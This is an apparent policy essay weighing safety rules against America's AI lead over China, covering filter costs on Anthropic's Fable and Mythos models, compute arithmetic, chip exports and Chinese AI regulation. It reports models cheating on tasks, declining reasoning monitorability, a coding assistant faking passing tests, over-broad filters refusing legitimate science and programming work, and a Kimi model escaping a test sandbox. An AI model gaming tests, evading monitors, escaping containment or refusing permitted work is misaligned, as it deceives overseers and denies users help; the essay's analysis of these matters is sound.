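Another safeguard depends on people being able to read a model's reasoning. If a model is going to cheat on a task, its plan may appear in the reasoning it writes before answering, where a person or another AI system can catch it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures whether a person can follow the written reasoning and whether it includes every step the model needed to reach its answer.

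The drawbacks of keeping a model's reasoning readable are harder to measure. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* examined how well monitors catch misbehaviour and found that longer reasoning is easier to supervise. Longer reasoning also takes more computing, as Particle.news notes in *OpenAI Publishes Framework Showing Chain‑of‑Thought Monitoring Bests Output‑Only Oversight*. A developer can therefore improve oversight by letting a model write more, but the customer waits longer and somebody pays for the extra text.

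Requiring readable reasoning may limit models' capability more in the future than it does now. Companies now get readable reasoning mostly as a by-product of training models on human text, so they give up little by keeping it. If one of them found a much faster way for models to reason that people couldn't read, the requirement would suddenly mean giving up that speed. Readability is already declining. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's own report on its Astra model, whose written reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

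### Fable and Mythos

Fable and Mythos are one model in two forms, so comparing them shows how much filters reduce capability, separately from any effect of safety training. The latest pair, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos has looser ones in those fields and is open to applications from organisations doing security work or biomedical research. When a filter flags a request to Fable, an older Anthropic model usually answers instead: Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology.

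Fable scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 75.3 on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The gap could easily be chance, because Anthropic put the standard error at 3.5 to 4.5 points when it ran the same test on earlier models.

Most of the capability loss is in the two restricted fields, where Anthropic publishes scores for Mythos but not for Fable. On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3 per cent and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 67.6 per cent. Fable's users probably lose more than that 8.7-point difference, because Fable sends flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, an older model than Opus 5.5.

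The restrictions mainly affect specialists. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable blocks most biology research tasks, writing code that exploits software flaws, and penetration testing, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Users approved for Mythos avoid most of these restrictions. When Anthropic released version 5.1 in September, only a set of American organisations had that access, though the company was working with the government to extend it to foreign partners. So at that time, the restrictions fell mostly on foreigners and on Americans without approval.

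When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it also restricted the model's use for work on building frontier models, at first without telling users. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). It later apologised and made the restriction visible.

The biology filters were also much broader in June, when Anthropic deliberately blocked almost every question in the field. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, once letting Opus 4.8 answer the blocked questions and once counting every refusal as a failure. Fable's overall score barely moved, from 75.14 to 74.92 per cent, though an average over many subjects can hide almost complete failure in one of them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 93.18 to 55.56 per cent, which took it from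 second place to 94th.

Anthropic has narrowed the filters three times since then. In August it cut the number of biology requests rerouted from Fable to a weaker model by about 85 per cent, which mostly helped students and people with everyday health questions. In September it let Fable 5.1 look for software flaws and cut interruptions from the cybersecurity filters in Claude Code, its programming tool, by about 60 per cent. In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests overall than Fable 5.1, and 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity requests. If the two cybersecurity figures are comparable, those filters now activate about a sixth as often as they did on Fable 5. Anthropic says the newest safeguards are as robust as the previous ones, though some of the earlier reduction came from allowing work it had previously blocked.

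The filters have also caught work unrelated to hacking. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, while Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) quotes a footnote in which Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where its "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". The tasks covered subjects such as physics simulation and formal proofs, and none was about cybersecurity.

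Better filters may not keep reducing the loss of capability, because the models are also becoming more dangerous. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking, according to its safety report. Fable 5.1's filters were more precise than those on Fable 5 but were still triggered more often than those on the less capable Opus 5.

### What a law would add

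No law required Anthropic to block biology questions. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while the company built a more precise filter. The crude filter therefore got Fable to most customers sooner. California's SB 53 leaves the choice of safeguards to the company, so repealing the law would not restore biologists' access.

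Some safety work also makes a better product. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 cheated less often during training than Mythos 5 and was less likely to ignore explicit limits while pursuing a user's goal. A programming assistant that fakes a successful test is both unsafe and bad at its job, and customers who want reliable software give a company enough reason to fix the problem.

To comply with the European Union's AI Act, Anthropic added an invisible watermark to the text its new Claude models write, which lets a detection tool estimate whether Claude wrote it. Anthropic says the watermark has no practical effect on quality.

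Opponents of regulation have a better case when a rule requires something that companies would not choose. *Alignment Pretraining* points out that developers are more likely to adopt a safety method if it reduces capability only slightly and is easy to add. The safeguards already in use are therefore the ones that companies found acceptable, and their effects on capability are weak evidence about the effects of measures that companies have avoided. A rule might, for example, require readable reasoning after a faster alternative appeared, or more filtering than a company thinks it needs. Such a rule could reduce capability much more, but its benefit could also be much larger, since companies would be unlikely to take these measures on their own.

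A law can also keep a safeguard in place after better ones exist. If a law had made Fable's June filters the minimum, or required official approval for every change, doctors and security workers would have waited longer for the improvements. Even without a safety law, the government has made Fable less useful to programmers, through the stricter filter that Anthropic added to get the model back on sale in July.

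Even an expensive filter does limited harm to a country's lead in building models. It restricts customers, but the developer's researchers and any outside organisations the developer approves can still use the unfiltered model. Safety training that damaged a model's reasoning would threaten the lead more directly, because it would weaken the model for everyone, including the people using it to build the next one.

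## How do these costs compare with what decides the lead?

The costs of a safety rule are measured in money, staff and computing, while a country's lead is measured in months or as a ratio of compute. We can compare them by converting both into time, estimating how many days a given cost would set a country back.

### The size of the lead

The United States has roughly ten times as much AI compute as China. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a paper for the research organisation Forethought, put the ratio at nine to one in October. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, cites a study that projects a ratio of about eleven to one if the US government tightens its limits on chip sales.

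The Institute for Progress, a think tank, gives a much higher figure. Its *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new compute as China in 2026. That figure covers only one year's chip production and assumes that China neither buys nor smuggles any American chips. China already has many American chips from earlier years, so the ratio of total compute is lower. The range is wide because the ratio depends on how much American developers will use a faster, less precise kind of arithmetic that only the newer chips can do.

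The gap between the two countries' best models is smaller. In July, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, put it at six to nine months (Seth 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Anthropic campaigns for tighter chip controls, so it has a reason to describe the lead as valuable and under threat. But Parrack, who thinks the US has room to slow down, also puts the lead in research at only a few months.

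People disagree about which of these leads matters. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim expected Chinese models to catch up but thought the United States would keep the more important advantage, total compute, because it determines how widely a country can use AI. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) makes the same argument and puts the American share of total compute at 77 per cent and China's at 12 per cent. Anthropic considers the capability of the best models the most important part of the competition. A cost that looks trivial relative to the compute lead could matter more relative to the model lead, so costs need to be compared with both.

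### From cost to time

If a rule adds 2 per cent to the cost of training a model, the same budget buys about 2 per cent less compute, and a tenfold compute advantage shrinks to 9.8-fold. Scott Alexander made this calculation on Astral Codex Ten, using 2 per cent as his upper estimate for the combined cost of current rules and the likely next round.

Turning that loss into time requires one more number, the yearly growth in the compute that developers use to train their largest models. If a cost of *c* reduces the compute a developer can afford, and training compute multiplies by *g* each year, then

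*days lost* = 365 × ln(1 + *c*) / ln(*g*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula gives the time a developer needs to grow back to where it would have been without the cost. With fourfold growth a year, the results are:

| Change | A tenfold advantage becomes | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that adds 1% to training costs | 9.9-fold | 3 days |
| A rule that adds 2% | 9.8-fold | 5 days |
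| A rule that adds 10% | 9.1-fold | 25 days |
| Ten rules that each add 10% | 3.9-fold | 8 months |
| Loss of the whole advantage | Parity | 20 months |

The growth rate is an assumption, but small costs cause only short delays at any plausible rate. A 10 per cent cost would take 32 days to make up with threefold growth a year, and 19 days with sixfold growth. The last row also fits Alexander's estimate that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years.

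American models are only six to nine months ahead, rather than the 20 months that American compute would suggest, partly because more companies share the American total. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which the formula converts to 11 months. Much of the remaining difference could be because Chinese developers copy American models.

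A loss of five days is about 3 per cent of a six-month model lead. The loss may be smaller if a rule affects only the training of finished models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that in 2024 OpenAI used most of its compute for research, rather than for training its public models and running them for users.

The fourth row is the one that should worry defenders of regulation. Alexander supposed that his estimate was too low by a factor of ten, so that a rule cost 10 per cent, and that governments then passed ten such rules. He conceded that this could tip a close race, and the formula gives a loss of eight months, which is most or all of the model lead. No legislature is considering anything so expensive, but the size of the total strengthens Rohit Krishnan's warning that small duties tend to grow.

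### Losses that accumulate

A rule that makes training 2 per cent more expensive puts a developer five days behind, and the delay stays at five days as long as the developer's compute keeps growing at the same rate. A rule that slows progress itself does more damage because the delay grows every year. A company that works 5 per cent more slowly loses about 18 days a year. It would be three months behind after five years and would lose a six-month lead after ten.

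A fixed testing delay, by contrast, does not grow from one model to the next, as long as the company keeps working while it waits. The 5 per cent slowdown at first sets a company back less than a 30-day review does, but after about 20 months it sets the company back more.

Critics' best argument is that a compliance cost that looks fixed can turn into a slowdown. The Carnegie Endowment describes how an advantage in compute builds on itself. More chips lead to better products, which bring in more revenue, which pays for more research. A company that spends money on compliance has less to put into that cycle.

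Parrack thinks that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast, so research speed rises with roughly the square root of compute. By this rough estimate, a rule that made all of a developer's research compute 10 per cent more expensive would slow its research by almost 5 per cent, a loss of about 17 days a year. A 2 per cent increase would slow research by 1 per cent, or less than four days a year. Over a decade that comes to a little over a month, which is much less than the lead.

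The friction that Krishnan describes on Strange Loop Canon could make the loss larger. If it slowed a company by 6 per cent, the company would lose 22 days a year and use up a six-month lead in a little over eight years. Even a few weeks would be a serious loss if AI systems started to speed up the development of their successors.

### Chip sales

American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best AI chips, and the US government restricts their sale to China. Chinese factories can't make up the difference. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. American export decisions therefore have a large effect on how much computing power China gets.

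In October 2025 IFP estimated that, with no exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 31 times as much new compute as China in 2026. According to Alexander, by IFP's figures, smuggling at its usual rate would reduce that to about ten times. Legal sales of the B30A, a cut-down version of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, would reduce it to less than four times. In IFP's most aggressive scenario, other American companies also sell comparable chips, and China gains 1.1 times as much compute as the United States.

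A fall from 31 to four cuts the American advantage by a factor of almost eight. To have the same effect, a safety rule would have to make compute nearly eight times as expensive for every American developer. The highest cost estimate for any rule now under discussion is a few per cent.

The Trump administration refused to allow sales of Blackwell chips to China, but in December 2025 it agreed to sales of the H200, the best chip of the previous generation, Hopper. IFP had estimated that unlimited H200 sales would cut America's advantage in new compute from 21–49 times to 1.2–6.7 times. Its analysts thought Chinese developers could use H200s to build training clusters as powerful as American ones for about 50 per cent more, a premium the Chinese government could partly cover.

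A rule published in January caps exports of each chip at half of its American sales. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) calculated that this would let China buy almost 900,000 H200s or their equivalent, more than twice what Chinese factories were likely to make that year. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD to companies with Chinese ties, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The two companies had asked to sell 3.4 million. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) lists 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon links to the Chinese military.

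If the sellers had delivered every approved chip, China's supply of new AI chips for the year, excluding smuggled ones, would have more than tripled. They may have delivered far fewer, because approved sales are not always completed. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

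Washington has since moved towards tighter controls. Export law had long covered selling chips but not renting them, and Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their best models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule against this. Overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must now identify their users, and chip sales to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries need additional licences, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Four days later Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place".

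Congress wants to go further. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a set of chip bills for the annual defence package (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). One would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, while H200 sales would still be decided case by case (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). When legislators first moved to add the measures in July, Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

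### The charge of inconsistency

Alexander accuses some opponents of safety rules of ignoring this difference in scale. His main example is David Sacks, who cited the race with China when he fought safety rules. As a White House adviser, Sacks also worked to loosen controls on chip exports, which Nvidia lobbied for too. Alexander asks why anyone who fears a 1 per cent cost to American developers would accept a policy that could shrink a thirtyfold advantage to less than twofold.

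The best-known reply from supporters of chip sales is that China will build its own chip industry faster if it can't buy American chips, whereas sales keep its developers dependent on American technology. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, argues that the controls in the defence bill would harm the American chip industry. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* takes a middle position. It would allow sales of chips that match what China can already make in large numbers, so that American companies could compete with Huawei there, but limit the quantity to protect the American advantage in compute.

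The evidence for the dependence argument is weak. IFP points out that Beijing banned imports of two weaker Nvidia chips, apparently to promote Chinese alternatives, so it was limiting its dependence while it could still buy American chips. Chinese factories can't meet demand, so American chips mostly add to the country's supply rather than replace it. Just Security adds that Huawei is working to make Nvidia's programming software run on other companies' chips, which would remove much of the reason to stay with Nvidia.

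Another reply is that scarcity forces Chinese developers to become more efficient. Alexander answers that Chinese models are no more efficient than American ones, and that if scarcity helped, strict safety rules should help American developers too. Anthropic argues that developers need compute to run the experiments that lead to more efficient methods.

Even so, the charge of inconsistency is more about certain people than about safety rules. Someone who sincerely believes that chip sales strengthen the United States can oppose both kinds of restriction without contradiction. The charge also doesn't apply to people like Krishnan, who is wary of safety rules but thinks chip embargoes are probably good, even though they help Huawei. And a large loss from chip sales doesn't cancel a small loss from regulation, since a country could suffer both. The comparison is most useful for deciding what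 deserves attention, and anyone whose main concern is the lead should spend far more effort on chips than on disclosure laws.

### Power and talent

China leads in some of the other things developers need. Chhabra's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, reports that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times what the United States added. Chinese grids keep 80 to 100 per cent more capacity than they need, while American regional grids typically keep about 15 per cent, so a new American data centre is more likely to wait for electricity. China also produces far more science and engineering graduates, though the United States attracts many researchers from abroad, including from China.

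If training compute grows fourfold a year, it rises by about 12 per cent a month. By the formula, an electricity shortage that delayed American developers' new computing capacity by one month would set them back as much as a rule that made training 12 per cent more expensive. Approving power lines faster could therefore do more for the lead than repealing every current disclosure law.

### Copying, theft and security duties

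Rivals can also catch up by taking what American companies have already built. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chhabra said in July that the American lead could have been 12 to 18 months if Chinese companies had not done this, which would mean that distillation has halved the lead. He said Anthropic was closing "on the order of millions of accounts per week" for involvement in distillation. The estimate comes from a company that wants the government to act against distillation, and no one can observe how Chinese models would have developed without it. But even if distillation had shortened the lead by only one month, that would still be six times the loss from a 2 per cent rise in training costs.

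Distillation also reduces the effect of a testing delay. A foreign company can't copy the outputs of a model it can't use, so a review that delays a release by 30 days also delays the copying.

Theft of a model's weights would be worse, because the thief would have the finished model at once. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal weights or research secrets. Citing a 2024 RAND report, Parrack also warns that the leading developers are not on course to protect themselves against government hackers.

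Some safety rules address this danger. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against theft, and Alexander calls it the strictest law on AI cybersecurity. It sets no minimum standard, so its effect depends on whether publication shames companies into doing better. The European Union's AI Act goes further and requires cybersecurity for the largest models. Safety campaigners also want chips that reveal their location, which would help catch smugglers. One of the proposals before the Senate would have the Commerce Department track chips for that purpose.

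Krishnan doubts that the security benefit matters much, because companies already have good reason to guard weights worth billions of dollars. He adds that stronger security would hold China back only if its progress came from theft or espionage, which he says "definitely does not seem to be the case". The evidence on distillation does not refute him, because distillers use a model through ordinary accounts without stealing its weights, so better data centre security would not stop them.

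His argument is weaker as a guide to the future. A future theft could still erase the lead, and a company has less to lose from one than the country does, so it may spend too little on prevention. If a theft would wipe out a six-month lead, a rule with security duties that puts American developers five days behind would break even by lowering the chance of such a theft by about three percentage points. A law that forced companies to fix serious weaknesses could plausibly do that, but there is little evidence yet that a duty to publish a security plan would.

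## How strictly does China regulate its own AI, and has that slowed it?

The calculations so far have covered only the costs of American rules to American developers. The argument against unilateral rules also depends on Chinese regulation being light, since equal burdens would give neither country an advantage. Eric Schmidt assumed it was light when he said China was not "busy stopping things". Chinese regulation is heavy for products offered to the public. The country's first binding national rules on AI took effect in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A Chinese company now needs government approval before releasing a chatbot to the public, which no American law requires. Chinese law requires much less on catastrophic risks, such as an AI system escaping human control.

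Sheehan (2026), who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, used this history to argue against opponents of Trump's June executive order. In *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, published the day after Trump signed the order, he counts more than half a dozen binding national rules in China and calls them the most burdensome in the world. He points out that China largely caught up with the United States over the same four years.

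### The rules so far

The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which began as the agency in charge of online content, and its first AI rules grew out of that job. According to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), officials worried that apps such as Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, were replacing the top stories the Party had approved with whatever each user liked to watch. They also feared that deepfakes would spread convincing false news.

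| In force from | Subject | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Recommendation algorithms | Register the algorithm; let users switch off personalised recommendations; promote approved values |
| January 2023 | Deepfakes ("deep synthesis") | Label AI-generated content; check users' real names |
| August 2023 | Generative AI | Screen training data, test the model and register the service before a public launch |
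| September 2025 | Labelling | Put a visible label on AI-generated content and a hidden one in the file's metadata |
| January 2026 | Amended Cybersecurity Law | General provisions on AI research, ethics and the monitoring of risks |

Some of the early duties had little effect. The 2022 rule required platforms to "actively transmit positive energy", which Singer and Sheehan consider too vague to enforce. But the rule also created a national register of algorithms. By running it, officials learned what information was worth asking for, and they later adapted the register for chatbots.

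The 2023 measures on generative AI matter most to developers of general models. The CAC's first draft, in April, would have made companies guarantee the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of all their training data and model output, which no developer could have done. Chinese scholars published articles proposing softer wording, and Baidu, which had just opened its Ernie Bot to invited users, quietly lobbied for the same thing. The final version, in July, adopted many of their suggestions. The details went into technical standards, which companies and researchers help write and which gave developers a clearer way to comply.

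Labelling shows how a Chinese regulatory requirement develops. Sheehan, in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, traces it to the algorithm rule of autumn 2021. Regulators barely enforced it at first, but they developed it through successive rules and standards and had settled the details by autumn 2025. This history fits Rohit Krishnan's warning that small duties grow well, although companies also had plenty of time to prepare over those four years.

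The amended Cybersecurity Law is mainly a statement of policy. It brings AI into one of the country's basic laws and commits the state to supporting research and monitoring risks, but it sets no test for models to pass. The draft rules on human-like chatbots that the CAC published in December 2025 are more specific. They would require a company offering an artificial companion to remind users to take a break after two hours, and to have a person take over the conversation if a user threatened suicide. By June 2026, Sheehan was listing psychological harm to users among the subjects covered by Chinese AI regulation.

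Sheehan's list also includes job losses. The government's "AI+" plan to spread AI through the economy called for assessments of the risk to employment, and a national standard now includes guidance on how to do them, but in the spring of 2026 they were not yet mandatory. Counting every published document as an enforceable duty would therefore overstate the burden of China's AI rules.

China still has no general AI law like the European Union's. It planned one, but put it off after ChatGPT appeared and its leaders decided that catching up came first. It has now revived the plan. A senior Foreign Ministry official told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up its research into broader legislation, and officials have since announced plans for a law covering the full life cycle of AI, as Thorbecke (2026) reported on 1 December in *The AI arms race has a new front*. If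 "full life cycle" includes training, Chinese regulation could for the first time cover the development of models as well as their release.

### Before a public launch

A company that wants to offer a new chatbot to the Chinese public starts by checking its training data. Under the standard that the CAC's technical committee, TC260, published in early 2024, reviewers read a random sample of at least 4,000 items, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable. The company may not use any source in which more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or harmful.

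Next the company tests the model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination, commercial misconduct and inaccurate answers. At least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable.

A model could pass most of this test by declining to discuss anything sensitive, so the standard includes two more sets of questions. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of one set and no more than 5 per cent of the other, which includes ordinary questions about Chinese history, culture and politics. The standard therefore limits how many harmless requests a model may refuse, at least on the subjects the censors care about, while American developers decide this for themselves.

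The company then submits its results and registers the service with the CAC, whose specialised teams check how the model handles political questions. If they are not satisfied, the company has to adjust the model and wait.

The testing itself is a fairly small burden. Putting a few thousand questions to a model takes little computing, and writing the questions and judging the answers takes far less time than the thousands of hours that testers spent attacking Claude Fable 5. Most of the early burden was delay. Sheehan reports that some companies waited several months to learn whether they could launch. Baidu let invited users try Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to everyone at the end of August, two weeks after the measures took effect. Baidu would have spent some of those five months improving the product anyway.

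Approvals have since become more frequent. The CAC registered 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. The measures were in force for only four and a half months of 2023, so the monthly rate rose from about 14 to about 20. Singer and Sheehan take the increase as a sign that officials have grown more confident in their ability to control what models write, though part of it could be because more companies applied. Sheehan adds that regulators had only a crude understanding of algorithms in 2022 but learned a great deal from years of meetings with companies, which made enforcement "far more streamlined and reasonable".

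The regime has a large, intentional gap. The 2023 measures don't apply to an organisation that develops or uses generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can train and experiment on any model, and have its own engineers write code with it, without registering anything. A factory can likewise use a model internally. Chinese developers can therefore keep working on their next model while the CAC examines the previous one.

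China's rules on public releases are much heavier than America's. But the wait before release delays revenue from Chinese customers and has little direct effect on research. If an American law slowed the development of models, Chinese censorship would not cancel the loss, so China's rules should give only limited comfort to Americans worried about the lead.

Some government pressure on developers comes from outside the AI rules. Singer and Sheehan write that after DeepSeek's success in early 2025, provincial officials reportedly began screening investors who wanted to meet the company and told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff. Some employees reportedly handed in their passports. The authorities also directed leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. These measures might hurt DeepSeek by cutting it off from money and ideas, or help it by keeping its best people,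 but they probably affect its research more than a test on political questions does.

### Catastrophic risk

Chinese officials have written about AI escaping human control for more than two years, mostly in non-binding documents. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) dates the first explicit official scenario to September 2024, when a safety framework appeared under the CAC's guidance. Its drafters could not rule out that a future AI would obtain resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. An expanded version a year later added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance.

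A third version followed in September 2026. Thorbecke describes it as adding the risk of losing control of AI, but that risk had been in the frameworks since the first version. The repetition is still informative because labelling also began as a loosely worded duty that regulators tightened with each new document, and these frameworks could be at an early stage of a similar process.

The closest thing to a specific duty so far concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In May 2026 the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines that require developers to improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent. The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a danger and leave final decisions to the user. Chinese standards allow but don't require developers to commission outside safety assessments.

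As a result, most safety work on Chinese frontier models has been voluntary, and for years companies published very little of it. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, which found that developers had published safety reports for only 3.6 per cent of them (about 31). Around the start of 2025, sixteen Chinese companies announced safety commitments similar to those made by companies from around the world at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

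Chinese AI companies' safety practices changed noticeably this autumn. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside evaluations of severe risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek paid another organisation to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and then released its weights in stages, and Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship model closed. Moonshot AI deliberately reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a small loss of capability for the sake of safety, similar to the one Anthropic's customers accept when they use Fable instead of Mythos.

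Moonshot had a particular reason to be careful, because in August its earlier model, Kimi K3, got around the barriers of a closed testing environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Thorbecke thinks the new efforts are "punching holes" in the American argument that safety must wait because of China, but doubts they will be enough. They show that Chinese companies are willing to put some resources into safety without being forced to. But a company can drop a voluntary test when a competitor is about to release a better model, and a few careful releases in one autumn are little evidence of what these companies will do under pressure.

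On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published an article warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Some Chinese readers understand "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". Sheehan considers the article's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Other readers may see the article as the journal's own opinion and not a change of policy, and it did not call for slower development.

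Chinese companies are pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their own successors. This could produce an intelligence explosion. Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". No Chinese rule prevents companies from pursuing it. Tang Jie, one of Z.ai's founders, has said that making such systems safe will require international cooperation.

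The Party has its own reasons to want AI under control. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six main risks in September, including one to the security of the political regime. Chen also named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as serious threats to China's infrastructure. A government that fears losing power has little interest in AI that nobody can control. But it may worry more about how people use AI than about AI acting on its own. Sheehan told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that China's leaders mainly see AI as a way to strengthen many other industries. They have not shared the long-standing American assumption that all AI development leads towards general human-level intelligence.

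The third premise therefore holds better for laws like SB 53 than China's overall regulation suggests. Chinese developers have no clear legal duty to publish a safety framework or report serious incidents. Sheehan is right that they face a heavier burden overall, but most of that burden has a different purpose. Opponents of American rules can fairly say that these requirements are unilateral, but they still have to show that the requirements are burdensome enough to matter.

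### The catch-up

When the measures on generative AI took effect in mid-2023, the best Chinese models were far behind the best American ones and looked likely to fall further behind. A year and a half later, DeepSeek released models so good that American technology companies lost hundreds of billions of dollars in market value. Sheehan acknowledges that the rules made some companies wait months for approval and led others to give up on generative AI for the public and turn to industrial uses instead.

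In his view, policy matters far less than researchers, money and computing power, and he doesn't claim that regulation helped China catch up. China produces more top AI researchers than any other country, and companies like Alibaba have the engineers and equipment to build on a large scale. He also credits the way Beijing regulates, which officials call "small, fast, flexible". Regulators issue narrow rules on particular problems quickly, revise them often, and leave the details to technical standards.

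This is good evidence that regulation and competitiveness can go together, but much weaker evidence that regulation does little to slow AI companies. One reason is that Chinese policy moves in cycles, according to the history Sheehan wrote with Scott Singer. When leaders feel technologically strong, they tighten control, and when they feel weak, they loosen it to let companies grow. After ChatGPT made them feel weak, they softened the draft measures, postponed the general AI law and gave the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, a leading role beside the CAC. The CAC reportedly began offering to help companies comply.

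China's catch-up thus took place under rules that the government had relaxed for that purpose. Opponents of American regulation could reasonably cite this, since Beijing, when it feared falling behind, acted as if strict rules would set it back. Zhang Linghan, a prominent Chinese legal scholar, titled an analysis of the change "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". Beijing thought the April draft would be too burdensome, but Chinese developers managed well under the July version, which still required approval before launch and was much stricter than anything American companies faced at the time.

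Several things unrelated to China's AI rules also helped its developers. Tarun Chhabra estimates that distillation may have halved the American lead. Open-weight models and published research spread new methods quickly. The American chip controls of October 2022 hurt less than Beijing had feared, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the limits. Censorship and other rules kept the main Western competitors out of China, so a Chinese chatbot waiting for approval did not lose users to ChatGPT the way a delayed American chatbot might lose them to a rival.

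Followers also have an easier task than leaders, because they know the goal is reachable and can copy much of the leaders' work. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers. They expect American companies to solve the hard problems of alignment and security, and then plan to "piggyback on that work". Rules that have little visible effect on a country while it is catching up might slow it more once it has to make the advances itself, so China's record is an uncertain guide to how the same rules would affect the United States.

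China's catch-up alone provides little evidence of whether regulation slowed its developers. Suppose they started 18 months behind, gained 12 months from talent, copying and open research, and lost three months to regulation. They would end up nine months behind, having closed half the gap despite heavy regulation. Without the regulatory delay, they would be six months behind, and it would still look as if a heavily regulated country was catching up. That three-month difference is as large as the range of Chhabra's estimate of today's lead. To detect it, researchers would have to compare companies or products that the measures covered with similar ones that they did not. Sheehan's account relies instead on the sequence of events.

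The harm from companies leaving the field is the hardest to judge. A country's place in the race depends on its best few developers, so it may lose little when weaker ones turn to factory software, and their engineers and chips may go to stronger competitors. But the country could also lose a company that would have become important. DeepSeek was a small, obscure offshoot of a hedge fund until it began to challenge the American leaders. Its early reputation rested less on a popular app than on research and open-weight models, which the measures on public services affect least.

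Sheehan notes that American developers have since regained some of their advantage, with Mythos as the main example. He attributes the recovery to America's much greater supply of capital and compute, and he is probably right, given the size of the compute gap. An opponent of regulation might credit America's lighter regulation instead. But if compute explains why the Americans pulled ahead again, then talent, copying and open research can explain why the Chinese caught up, and neither change is much evidence of regulation's effect.

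### The crackdown of 2020 to 2022

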